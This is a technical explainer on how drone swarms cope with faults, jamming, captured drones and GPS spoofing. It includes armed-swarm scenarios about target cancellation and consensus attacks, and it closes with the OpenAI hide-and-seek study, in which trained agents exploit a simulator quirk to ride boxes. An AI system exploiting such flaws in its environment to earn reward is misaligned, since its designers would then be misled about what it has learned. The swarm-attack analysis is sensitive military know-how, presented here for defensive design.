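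Neighbours can instead detect a fault from how a drone behaves. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016), each robot simulates its neighbours and flags any that depart from the prediction. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) compares robots with one another. Each robot records short samples of its own speed, turning and power use. The method treats a sample as more suspicious if it keeps recurring in that robot and less suspicious if other robots behave the same way. In simulations with up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors gradually wore out, this kept average performance between 70% and 97% of the ideal. Comparison relies on most of the drones being healthy, so if dust or ice degrades most of them at once, the healthy ones look abnormal.

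A swarm that has lost radio contact has to detect faults by camera, and a moving robot cannot easily tell its neighbour's motion from its own. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, base a solution on locusts, which march in short bursts. Their simulated robots move for one to two seconds, stop for a little over half a second, and treat any neighbour that stays still throughout the pause as possibly faulty.

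Two healthy robots that pause together will suspect each other of being faulty. In a group of 40 with no faults, each robot wrongly suspected between 10% and 20% of its neighbours. When the robots ignored or avoided all their suspects to prevent anchoring, the swarm split into groups that went off in different directions.

Shefi and colleagues got round this by having each robot treat a suspect as faulty with a probability of one half at each step, and as healthy otherwise. Healthy suspects still attract their neighbours often enough to hold the group together, while stuck robots lose much of their influence. With eight of the 40 robots stuck, the group aligned almost as well as it would have with perfect detection, whereas without any detection it failed to move together. The method slows the swarm because some robots are always standing still. A quadcopter could use it by hovering, although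 wind would make the measurement less accurate. A fixed-wing drone could not, because it cannot stop.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are especially common when faults are rare. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) study faults that come and go, such as a position reading that is wrong for a second. Each simulated robot receives position data by two routes through the swarm and compares the two versions. In one set of tests, with 1% of readings faulty and little radio noise, the method caught about 27% of the faults and wrongly flagged about 33% of the sound readings. Out of 1,000 readings, that is roughly three genuine alarms and 327 false ones.

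This is tolerable in Oğuz and colleagues' method, because a robot that suspects a fault only switches to its other route until the problem passes. In a simulated swarm of 200, the formation collapsed within 25 seconds without the method, but nearly all the robots held their places with it. When the fault rate then rose to 35% for 20 seconds, about half of them were lost, and more than 30 were still in formation at the end. The method assumes that the robot leading the formation has no faults and that at least one sound route to it exists.

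Permanently excluding drones on such weak evidence would soon leave the swarm with too few. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones needs at least 80 to work, and its checks wrongly exclude 1% of the remaining healthy drones every minute. On average, it would fall below 80 after 23 minutes, even if none were faulty. A designer should therefore match the response to the strength of the evidence and keep it reversible for as long as possible.

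Even after a swarm correctly excludes a faulty drone, the drone has to go somewhere. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) shows in simulation that robots shut down on the spot can block a corridor for the rest. He proposes that robots return to base at the first signs of wear, while they still can, and reports that this worked at least as well as shutting them down in almost all the cases he tested. The argument for returning early is stronger for drones in flight, because a drone that shuts down falls on whatever is below it.

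## What happens when jamming cuts the links between drones

Jamming can break up a swarm even when every drone works properly. A link fails when the jammer's noise drowns out a neighbour's signal at the receiver, so long links and links near the jammer tend to fail first. When only some drones can still exchange messages, the swarm may just take longer to agree, or it may split into groups that operate separately.

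### Algebraic connectivity

Engineers represent a swarm as a network, with a dot for each drone and a line for each working link. The Laplacian matrix of this network has one eigenvalue of zero for every separate part. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, called the algebraic connectivity, is therefore zero when the network has split. Otherwise it sets the speed of the consensus rule, so a small value means the drones agree slowly.

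If twelve drones all communicate with one another, the algebraic connectivity is 12. Suppose jamming splits them into a group of seven and a group of five, leaving every link inside each group intact but only one link between the groups. The algebraic connectivity falls to 0.26, so agreement takes about 45 times as long. If the link between the groups also fails, the algebraic connectivity is zero.

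A low value does not always mean a split is close. The ring of 20 nodes that Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe has a value of only 0.48, yet at least four links must fail before any node loses contact with the rest. The drones would also struggle to monitor the value themselves, because each detects only its own links. When the last link between the seven and the five breaks, ten of the twelve drones detect no change in their own links.

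In a swarm with different types of drone, two parts of the network may be connected by a dedicated relay drone. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) warns that the network can split if this relay fails. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) states that one broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole swarm. This could happen if a drone that no longer receives signals from one neighbour drifts out of range of the others.

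### Why flocks fragment

A flock can fragment without jamming. In *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, Olfati-Saber (2004) analysed a model that combines Reynolds's three rules in one formula. Each drone tries to keep a distance $d$ from every neighbour within range $r$ and to match its neighbours' velocities. He proved that if the flock stays together and connected, its members almost always end up evenly spaced and flying at the same velocity.

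But the proof assumes that the flock stays connected, and in most cases it doesn't. A flock of more than about ten members that starts from random positions will probably break up, and once two subgroups are out of range, nothing pulls them back together. In one simulation, 40 members with a range of 8.4 units started in a square about 80 units wide. After 18 seconds they had split into nine small flocks and three single members, all moving further apart.

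Olfati-Saber's remedy resembles the common target that Reynolds gave his boids. Each drone adds a third term to its acceleration, which pulls it towards a moving target:

$$-c_1(q_i - q_r) - c_2(p_i - p_r)$$

Here $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the drone's position and velocity, $q_r$ and $p_r$ are those of the target, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the pull. The target is imaginary, and each drone calculates the target's course from data loaded at the start, so the drones need no further messages about it. Olfati-Saber proved that, with this term, every member stays within a fixed distance of the group's centre, even if the flock starts in disconnected pieces. In a simulation, 150 scattered members gathered into a single flock.

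However, drones can be close together without being able to communicate. Olfati-Saber proved that the flock stays close, but only conjectured that its final arrangement is always a connected network. His model also assumes that any two drones within range have a link, and jamming in effect shortens the range. In his simulations, the range $r$ is only 1.2 times the intended spacing $d$. If the drones learned one another's positions by radio, jamming that cut the range by more than a sixth would leave evenly spaced drones with no neighbours. They would all head for the same target without knowing where the others were.

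A shared target still guides the flock after the links fail if each drone knows its own position, but it does not help the drones agree on which drone does which task.

### Dividing tasks by bids

Drones can share out tasks without a central planner by holding an auction. The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced. It works in three steps:

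1. Each drone builds a list of tasks for itself, adding whichever task gains it the most, and bids the amount of that gain.
2. It tells its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task and which drone made it.
3. A drone that learns of a higher bid gives up the task. It also gives up everything it added to its list afterwards, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that the lost task would be part of its route.

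The drones repeat these steps until no list changes. Under reasonable assumptions about how drones score tasks, Choi and colleagues proved that the process always ends with no two drones holding the same task. The result holds even if the drones have inconsistent information about their surroundings, because they settle conflicts by comparing bids.

The drones do not all have to be in contact at once. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *CC-OPI* that links may come and go, as long as the links that work at some point within each limited period would together connect the whole swarm. If drone A can reach B in one second and B can reach C in the next, A's bid still gets to C. Jamming that separates two groups for the rest of the mission breaks this condition. Each group can still finish its own auction and produce a plan with no internal conflicts, so neither has any sign of a problem.

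### Twelve drones and a cancelled target

Suppose twelve armed drones have divided four targets among themselves, with three drones for each. One drone sees people beside target D and broadcasts a cancellation. At that moment jamming splits the swarm into groups of seven and five, and only the group of seven has received the cancellation.

Each group treats the other as lost and holds a new auction for every target it knows of. The group of seven divides up A, B and C, while the group of five divides up A, B, C and D. Every drone has followed its rules, but A, B and C now each have two sets of attackers that aren't coordinating, and the smaller group's targets include the one with people beside it.

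The designer could add a rule that a group may act only if it contains a majority of the drones launched, which here means at least seven. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, so the swarm can never carry out two conflicting plans.

| Situation | Every group may act | Only a majority may act |
|---|---|---|
| Split into seven and five; the seven know of the cancellation | Plans conflict; the five attack D | The seven attack A, B and C; the five hold |
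| Split into seven and five; the five know of the cancellation | Plans conflict; the seven attack D | The seven attack all four targets, including D; the five hold |
| Split into six and six | Plans conflict | Nobody acts |
| Six drones destroyed | The other six carry on | The other six hold |

The second row is the most worrying for an armed swarm. A majority rule ensures that at most one group acts, but that group may be the one that missed the cancellation. Requiring all twelve drones to confirm the target just before an attack would protect the people at D, but the loss of a single drone would then end the mission.

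If each of twelve drones is equally likely to end up in either of two groups, the chance of an even split is about 23%. Launching thirteen drones would rule out a tie between two groups, but a split into three could still leave no group with a majority.

In the last row, six drones have been destroyed rather than cut off. The six survivors could safely carry on because no other group exists, but they cannot tell destroyed drones from jammed ones, since both are silent. The designer can make unnecessary stops less likely by letting a majority update the membership. If three drones disappear, the remaining nine can agree that the swarm now has nine members, so five then make a majority. The missing three still hold, because they are not a majority of the original twelve. This works for gradual losses, but destroying six drones at once would still stop the swarm, and so would jamming that divides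 it evenly. The rule also relies on every drone reporting truthfully, which a compromised drone may not do.

### Keeping the radio links working

One way to prevent such conflicts is to fly in a formation that keeps the network connected. Liu and Zhang argue that this hampers the search in difficult terrain when radio range is 250 metres or less, because the drones can't spread out over the search area and some of them serve mainly as relays.

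A relay flying high above the others can relieve them of this work. In a flight in Oklahoma, a V-BAT drone from the US company Shield AI relayed messages between a ground station and several Hornet drones, according to Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. The drones received new instructions through the network during the flight, so they were still under external control. The article reports no measurements under jamming. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* rates dedicated high-altitude relays as more robust than a network of equals, but this robustness depends on the relay surviving, and an enemy has an obvious reason to attack it first.

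Tests of radio links usually measure packet loss, the share of messages that do not arrive. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports indoor flights with six drones that lost 0.2% of their messages. The drones swapped places across a circle, disturbing one another with their downdraughts, and then flew repeatedly to random points on its edge. They did not collide in about two hours of flying. This is good evidence that the planning software copes with ordinary radio faults, but jamming causes much heavier losses.

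In simulations reported in *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025), interceptor drones that hunted as a pack succeeded in 85–90% of missions when 20–40% of messages were lost, compared with 45–50% for conventional pursuit. The pack's success rate stayed above 80% when up to 60% of messages were lost.

High packet loss is still easier to survive than a split. If a drone sends ten messages a second and each has an independent 50% chance of being lost, the chance that its neighbour hears nothing in a given second is about one in a thousand. Random loss therefore acts mostly like extra delay, which is harmless up to a limit. A jammer can block the same link for minutes, and repeating the message does not help. To test how a swarm copes with jamming, designers should cut off neighbouring drones together. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) comes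 closer to this than most. Its tests on a simulated swarm of 34 drones include the loss of a whole region as well as random losses and 50% packet loss.

Simulated message loss rates may also be wrong for real equipment. Small drones carry light, low-power radios, and *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) finds that their message loss is hard to predict without field data.

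### Coordination by sight

Drones that can detect one another can coordinate without radio. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, flew five drones indoors and outdoors without communication or satellite positioning. Each used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to track its neighbours and avoid obstacles. Only the leader had the route. The others had no information about which drone was the leader, but they followed it by staying close to their neighbours.

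Choi and colleagues deliberately left out Reynolds's rule of matching neighbours' velocities. The rule helps a leaderless flock settle on a common velocity, but it can make a flock with a leader harder to steer. When the leader turns, most of a follower's neighbours are still flying in the old direction, so a follower that matched their average velocity would respond too weakly and might lose the leader.

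The flights that Choi and colleagues cite for camera-based coordination were similarly small, with three drones outdoors, four in a forest with ultraviolet sensors, and six in a controlled indoor space. Choi and colleagues chose LiDAR because cameras work poorly in low light and a single camera cannot easily judge distance. Even with LiDAR, one drone can block another from view. The group also depends on its leader for a destination, so if the leader crashes, the others can stay together but are left without one.

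Drones that can measure their neighbours' relative positions can keep formation without satellite positioning, but they may not know where the formation is. In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025), three hovering drones stopped using satellite positioning at the same moment, to imitate jamming. They kept formation without colliding, but the group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres per second. An observer could have predicted the formation's shape but not where it would end up. The drones still had measurements of one another's relative positions, so the flight did not test what happens when they lose track of their neighbours.

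A drone's position also conveys very little information. If the five drones in the example could see the other seven, they would know that the seven had survived, but not that target D was off the list. *Waggle Dance Inspired Motion Communication for Multiple UAVs in MuJoCo* (2026) addresses this problem in simulation with a drone that sends messages through its movements while up to five others watch by camera. The method is slow. In one test, the sender stopped after 26 seconds with its message incomplete. The watching drones in that test had to avoid navigating based on an incomplete message, and an armed swarm would need the same precaution.

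*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* concludes that swarms without communication are immune to jamming but coordinate less efficiently. The claim of immunity is reasonable for radio jamming, but smoke or fog could still blind drones that rely on sight. Sight works well for keeping a small group together, but there is much weaker evidence that drones could use it to auction targets among themselves.

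### Working apart and rejoining

Liu and Zhang accept that the swarm will split, and they try to limit the damage. They point out that separate groups tend to choose the same valuable tasks. When the groups meet again, ordinary bidding rules compare only the current bids, not the effort each drone has already put in. A drone may then have to abandon a task it has nearly reached and arrive too late for any other.

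Their method changes the bidding in several ways. Drones bid less for tasks far from their own area, so separate groups are less likely to choose the same ones. A drone on its final approach keeps its task even if another outbids it. Each task's status has a version number, so newer information replaces older when two groups meet. If a task is close to its deadline and no drone has taken it, distant drones may bid for it without the usual reduction for distance.

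In simulated rescue missions with a radio range of 250 metres, this method completed about 80% of the tasks. The standard bidding rules completed about seven percentage points fewer when drones could also replan in flight, and the usual approach, in which drones agree on everything before moving, completed about 20 points fewer. Drones using this method sent more messages and made some unnecessary journeys. That is acceptable in a rescue, because the second drone to arrive with food can leave.

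The method would need changes for weapons. Version numbers would let the five drones pick up the cancellation once they reconnected with the seven, but by then they might have attacked D. The protection for drones on final approach would also need an exception for cancellations, or a drone could receive the updated list, with its target removed, and still continue its approach.

### What a drone does when it hears nothing

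If a drone can neither receive signals from the others nor detect them with its sensors, it can only follow its default behaviour. Defence Blog lists what a Hornet may do when it can't reliably receive commands: follow its stored mission, return home, or carry on without being able to respond to new information. Designers can also program a drone to hover or land. A group without a majority needs such a default too, because five drones told to "hold" will eventually run out of battery.

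Default actions are the easiest remedy to predict, because each drone's behaviour no longer depends on its neighbours' messages. They can still cause conflicts if many drones follow them at once. For example, five drones that turn for home at the same moment may take the same route, and without links they can't coordinate their order. Giving each drone its own return height before launch would avoid most of these conflicts.

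The default also determines what an enemy gains by jamming. If drones go home when they lose contact, a jammer can end the mission without destroying anything. If they continue with their last plan, jamming cannot stop them, but no one can tell them that a target has been cancelled. For a search swarm, continuing is usually sensible, and DARPA's CODE aircraft did so when testers cut their link to the commander. For an armed swarm over a town, going home is much safer, even though the enemy can then end the attack by jamming.

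## How a few compromised drones or false signals can steer a swarm

Jamming deprives drones of information, while an adversary who captures a drone or transmits a false navigation signal gives the swarm wrong information. The drones may then stay coordinated while following the wrong heading. Designers cannot simply remove this weakness, because the same responsiveness between drones lets the swarm act on useful information that only a few of them have.

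### Leaders that nobody can recognise

Couzin, Krause and colleagues showed in 2005 how small a leading minority can be (*Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*). Their simulated animals follow much the same rules as those in the 2002 model that produced rings and travelling groups. A few "informed" animals also have a preferred direction, such as the way to food. Each of them combines it with its response to its neighbours:

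$$\mathbf{d}'_i = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i + \omega\,\mathbf{g}}{|\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i + \omega\,\mathbf{g}|}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the direction animal $i$ would take if it followed only its neighbours, $\mathbf{g}$ is the preferred direction, and $\omega$ is the weight the animal gives to its preference. The other animals have no preference and cannot tell which ones are informed. The informed animals send no signal and do not know whether any others are informed.

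The group still travelled in the preferred direction, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed animals to reach a given accuracy. Similarly, about 5% of a real honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. In groups of 50 with five informed animals, giving more weight to the preferred direction (a higher $\omega$) made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up.

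Couzin and colleagues then gave two subsets of a 100-member group different preferred directions. If the two directions were close, the group took the average. If they were far apart, it went with the larger subset, even when the split was six to five. The animals with a preference determined the group's direction, and the other 89 followed.

This suggests that storing the same destination in every drone would partly protect a swarm. Five captured drones might lead 95 that have no destination of their own, but probably not 95 that share one. The common target that Reynolds and Olfati-Saber gave every member of their flocks would then also help stop captured drones from steering the rest, as long as the adversary cannot change the stored data.

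Halloy and colleagues (2007) tested the effect of a hidden minority on real animals in *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*. They put cockroaches in a round arena one metre across with two shelters. Cockroaches like darkness and company, so they usually gather under one shelter, more often the darker one. The researchers wrapped small robots in filter paper that carried cockroach scent at its natural strength, and the cockroaches accepted them as companions. The robots wandered and rested by the same rules as the insects, staying longer where they had company.

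In 30 trials without robots, researchers gave groups of 16 cockroaches a choice between a darker and a lighter shelter. The groups settled on one shelter 22 times, and chose the darker one in 73% of those cases. The researchers then replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with robots that preferred the lighter shelter. These mixed groups chose the lighter shelter 61% of the time, compared with 27% for the cockroaches alone. In the other 39%, the cockroaches led the robots to the darker shelter.

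The robots made up a quarter of the group, far more than 5%, and they changed the odds without controlling the result. But they followed the cockroaches' rules except for one preference, so checking a single robot for odd behaviour would have revealed little. An observer who knew the cockroaches' rules but knew nothing about the robots would have predicted the wrong shelter more often than the right one.

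### One stubborn drone

The robots in the arena responded to the cockroaches as well as influencing them. A member that ignores its neighbours completely has more power.

Suppose four drones start with headings of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A fifth, which an adversary controls, always reports 90. At each step, every honest drone takes the average of all five headings, including its own. After one step all four are at 30 degrees, and from then on their common heading $x$ follows

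$$x(t+1) = \frac{4x(t) + 90}{5}$$

Their distance from 90 shrinks by a fifth at each step, from 60 degrees to 48, then to 38.4. After 20 steps they are within one degree of 90.

Adding honest drones slows the drift but does not change the swarm's final heading. With $n$ honest drones, each step multiplies the remaining angle by $n/(n+1)$, which is always less than 1. If 99 honest drones start with an average heading of 15 degrees, they need 430 steps to come within one degree of 90. At ten steps a second, that takes 43 seconds instead of two. The delay might give another safeguard time to stop the drift, which averaging alone cannot do.

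The drone with a weak motor that could not climb above 90 metres accidentally held its group down for the same reason. An adversary who controls the fifth drone can choose the value, and can then predict the swarm's heading better than its designer can.

### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a defence that needs only a small change to the averaging rule. The designer picks a number $F$, the number of liars that the swarm should withstand. At each step, every drone does the following:

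1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. It discards the $F$ highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with those below its own value.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

The drone does not have to work out which neighbour is lying, and it needs no map of the network.

In the same five-drone example with $F = 1$, the drone at 10 degrees receives 0, 20, 30 and 90. It discards the 0 and the 90, then averages 10, 20 and 30 to get 20. The drones at 20 and 30 also get 20. The drone at 0 has no lower neighbours, so it discards only the 90 and gets 15. It moves to 18.75 at the next step and keeps approaching 20, where the other three stay. None of the four ever includes the fifth drone's 90 in its average.

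The honest drones' average was 15 degrees, so the defence loses some accuracy because it discards honest values too. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the honest drones never leave the range of their starting values, here 0 to 30 degrees. A compromised drone that reports values within that range can still shift the result, but not beyond the range.

The proof assumes that no honest drone has more than $F$ liars among its neighbours. If two drones in the example reported 90 and $F$ were still 1, each honest drone would discard one 90 and keep the other, and all would drift to 90 again. The designer therefore has to guess the number of liars before launch. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) describes a known upper limit on that number as a basic assumption of this family of methods.

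### Why a jammed network weakens the defence

The drones in a swarm need to agree as well as stay within a safe range, and whether they agree depends on the links between them. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that when each compromised drone broadcasts the same false value to every recipient, the uncompromised drones are certain to agree if and only if the network is "$(F+1, F+1)$-robust".

For $F = 1$, one of two things must be true for every pair of non-overlapping groups of drones. Either every drone in one of the groups has at least two neighbours outside its own group, or the two groups together contain at least two such drones. A drone needs a second outside neighbour because it may discard the first one's value, and a single well-connected drone is not enough because it may be the one sending false values.

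If every drone communicates with every other, the network meets the condition for any $F$ below half the swarm. Five drones can then withstand two liars, and 100 can withstand 49. The limit is lower if liars can send different values to different neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) restates the classical result that agreement is then possible only if liars make up less than a third of the group, or at most 33 in 100. The number of liars must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Broadcast radio helps because every drone in range receives the same message.

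A large swarm can also withstand more than $F$ compromised drones in total if they are spread out. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that this is possible if no uncompromised drone has more than $F$ compromised neighbours and the network is "$(2F+1)$-robust". For $F = 1$, this robustness means that in any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with three or more neighbours outside that group.

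A swarm can fail to agree even when its network has many links. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member communicates with everyone in its own group and with two members of the other, so at least five members would have to fail before the network split. Suppose that all eight are honest drones, with one group flying at 0 degrees and the other at 40, and that $F = 2$. Every drone receives two values from the other group and discards both as the most extreme, so the groups never agree.

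Jamming makes this more likely. When it divided the twelve drones into groups of seven and five, a single link remained between them. With plain averaging, the two groups would still agree eventually, but slowly. With $F = 1$ and each group already settled on its own heading, the drones at the two ends of that link discard the only value they receive from the other group, so the defence can fragment a swarm that would otherwise have held together.

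The range guarantee still holds in a sparsely connected swarm, because its proof does not depend on how well the drones are connected. A drone sending false values can stop the honest drones from agreeing, but it can't pull them to 90 degrees. That failure is acceptable in a search swarm, but it could split an armed swarm into two groups with conflicting plans.

The drones would also find it hard to tell when they had lost the guarantee. To check the condition directly, a program has to examine every pair of groups, of which there are 261,625 in a swarm of 12 and about 100 trillion in a swarm of 30. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to using the condition in teams of moving robots, whose links change all the time. LeBlanc and colleagues give a method for building networks that meet the condition, but when an opponent is jamming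 the swarm, the jamming partly determines which links exist.

In sparse networks, designers can instead have each member permanently give some weight to its own starting value. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) simulated a network in which each member had only three neighbours and two members were malicious. This rule did better there than discarding extremes, which came with no guarantee in that network. In the five-drone example, suppose each honest drone gives half its weight to its starting heading and half to the average of all five reports. The four honest drones settle at 20, 25, 30 and 35 degrees. They do not agree exactly, and one ends up slightly outside the honest range, but all stay far from 90.

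Both defences, like the threshold for alarms, can stop a drone from warning the others when it is the only one that sees a real danger. They work much better for headings and heights than for warnings, which need a separate channel and some other check on who is sending them.

### Making members pay for false reports

Encryption and authentication can keep an outsider's drone from joining a swarm, but a captured drone already has valid keys. Researchers have therefore tried to limit each member's influence based on how it behaves.

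In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo gave each robot a stock of digital tokens that it needed to take part in the swarm's important decisions. The robots kept a blockchain, a shared ledger of which every member holds a copy, and a program on it distributed new tokens according to each robot's contribution. Byzantine robots, which sent false information because of a fault or on purpose, soon ran out of tokens and lost their influence. The researchers tested this with up to 24 real robots and with more than 100 in simulation, on a task in which the robots jointly measure something about their surroundings.

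Unlike the discarding rule, this method keeps a record of each robot's behaviour, so a robot that repeatedly sends false information loses influence. It also gives an adversary a reason to behave well at first. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested "smart" Byzantine robots in a swarm that trains a shared model. These robots contributed well enough to earn rewards, and when there were three or more of them, they consistently gained more tokens than the honest robots. They had not visibly damaged the model by then, but once they held a majority of the tokens, they could have changed their behaviour and manipulated the model together.

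*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes a swarm that can vote members out. In one experiment, Byzantine robots rapidly joined an initially healthy swarm, and two more arrived for every one removed. When newcomers could nominate others for removal almost immediately, the rate of mistaken identifications was consistently high. Losing honest robots could also stall the ledger, which prevented the swarm from removing more members or updating its shared estimate. An adversary could therefore also capture the swarm's power to expel members. Unlike an open swarm, a military swarm with fixed membership could refuse new members after launch.

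Ledgers depend on links between drones, and none of these results shows that they would work under heavy jamming. If the swarm split, each part could end up with a different record of what each drone had earned, and the parts would have to reconcile their records when they met again. Three drones that follow one another by camera could not keep a ledger.

### Searches for weaknesses in swarm software

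The averaging example is simple enough to solve on paper. Real swarm software also avoids obstacles, holds formation and divides tasks, so researchers look for weaknesses by fuzzing, or running the software many times with varied inputs until something goes wrong.

Jung, Ahad and colleagues applied this to simulated swarms in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022). Their tool adds one or more hostile drones that have no access to the swarm's messages and do not ram other drones. A mission counts as a failure if a swarm member crashes or the mission takes more than twice its usual time. The tool found 42 weaknesses across all four algorithms tested, and the developers confirmed every one.

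Four out of four is a striking result, but the sample was small and selected. Jung and colleagues started with 46 published algorithms, of which 26 would run. They excluded 22 of those because the drones did not really cooperate or because the software could not take in outside objects. The remaining four were research code, one of them from a master's thesis, so the result cannot be applied directly to a military product after years of testing. It does show that developers can overlook many flaws in code they know well.

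Each repair fixed its own flaw, but two repairs to the same algorithm conflicted. One made the drones wait for stragglers and the other made them avoid obstacles more strongly, and with both in place the swarm often stalled. After the researchers retuned the settings, another 24 hours of searching found no flaws in that algorithm. *LiTelFuzz* (2024) describes a later tool that also uses attack drones to search for logical flaws.

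Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) used their tool SwarmFuzz to test whether a false satellite position on one drone can cause other drones to crash. They extended the work in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). The table shows the share of simulated missions in which the newer version of the tool found such a weakness. Each range covers two sizes of position error, with 100 missions for each size.

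| Control algorithm | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 28–49% | 42–65% | 83–94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 61–75% | 87–99% | 97–100% |

Larger swarms did worse here, unlike in the averaging example, where more honest drones slowed the drift. Yao and colleagues attribute the worse results to crowding, since drones that are closer together have less room to avoid a collision.

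These figures measure how often the simulated swarms had a weakness that could be found, not the chance that a real attack would succeed. The search assumes an adversary who knows the route, the obstacles and the control algorithm, and the simulations had a fixed course and no wind.

The tool's first version found no weaknesses in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but its second version found them in 86.5% of missions with the same algorithm. A designer who had stopped after the first search would have found no weaknesses in the more vulnerable of the two algorithms. A failed search is weak evidence of safety unless the searcher can show that the tool would have found a flaw if there had been one.

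Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* also includes tests on Crazyflies, very small quadcopters. It reports that, with two leading collision-avoidance algorithms, a single piece of false data could push robots off course or even make them collide.

Discarding extreme values offers little protection against the false positions that Yao and colleagues studied, because these were close enough to the true positions to look like ordinary satellite error. The researchers recommend that each drone check its satellite position against its other sensors, and that developers allow for sensor errors when they tune a swarm.

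### When every honest drone is deceived

The other drones in a swarm can compare a captured drone with themselves, but a false signal from outside can reach the whole swarm at once. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed because jamming blocked their satellite navigation. A signal that misled all the drones in the same way would be harder to notice than jamming.

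Suppose five honest drones use the discarding rule with $F = 1$. A false navigation signal turns the headings of four of them by 40 degrees, so they start at 40, 50, 60 and 70 instead of 0, 10, 20 and 30. The fifth navigates by camera, so the signal does not affect it, and it starts at 15. The four affected drones each discard the 15 as the lowest value. The fifth receives only higher values and can discard only one of them, so it moves to 41.25 at the first step. All five settle on 50 degrees.

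The drones agree on a value within the range of honest starting values, as LeBlanc and colleagues proved they would under this rule. But the only drone that had the right heading has abandoned it. A token economy could make this worse if it scored each report by how well it matched the others, because the drone with the camera would then lose tokens for reporting the correct heading.

The drones cannot detect the error by comparing positions either. If every drone's position estimate is 200 metres too far east, the calculated distances between them are still correct. The three drones that drifted 100 metres without satellite positioning kept their formation the whole time, and the position data in a swarm misled by false signals would show an equally orderly formation.

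The swarm needs information from outside the false channel, such as a camera's view of a landmark, a compass or motion sensors. It also needs a rule for when different types of sensor disagree. In the example, the drones counted the camera's heading as one vote in five. If they had treated the camera and the satellite receivers as two separate sources, a gap of tens of degrees between them would have been a reason to stop trusting both until the disagreement was resolved.

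Choosing what the drones should do next is difficult because many of the usual fallbacks depend on the same navigation. A drone that uses a false position to return home will end up somewhere else, and one that checks that position against a stored boundary may cross the boundary without triggering an alarm. The circle around the salt flat would still hold even if the drones' position estimates were wrong, because battery life and top speed set its size.

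## Trained control policies and encounters between swarms

A designer who knows a swarm's averaging rule can change it after working out how an adversary might exploit it. This is much harder when nobody wrote the rules of the interaction, as when drones learn in simulation how to respond to one another or when swarms from two different builders meet.

### Learning by competition

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, often for a shared reward. Designers choose the reward, and the behaviour develops through training. Each agent's surroundings include other agents that are also learning, so when one side develops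 a new strategy, the other faces a new problem.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example. In simulations at the AI company OpenAI, teams of one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers, among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders scored a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any was visible, and the seekers scored the opposite. No agent received a reward for touching an object.

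After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last strategy, but two more appeared. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they started building.

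A designer who stopped training after the first 110 million games would have seen no sign of box riding. The strategies also depended on the training setup, and fewer of them appeared when the layout had less random variation. Box riding shows why the reality gap matters for drones, because a policy can come to rely on a quirk of the simulator that does not exist in real air.

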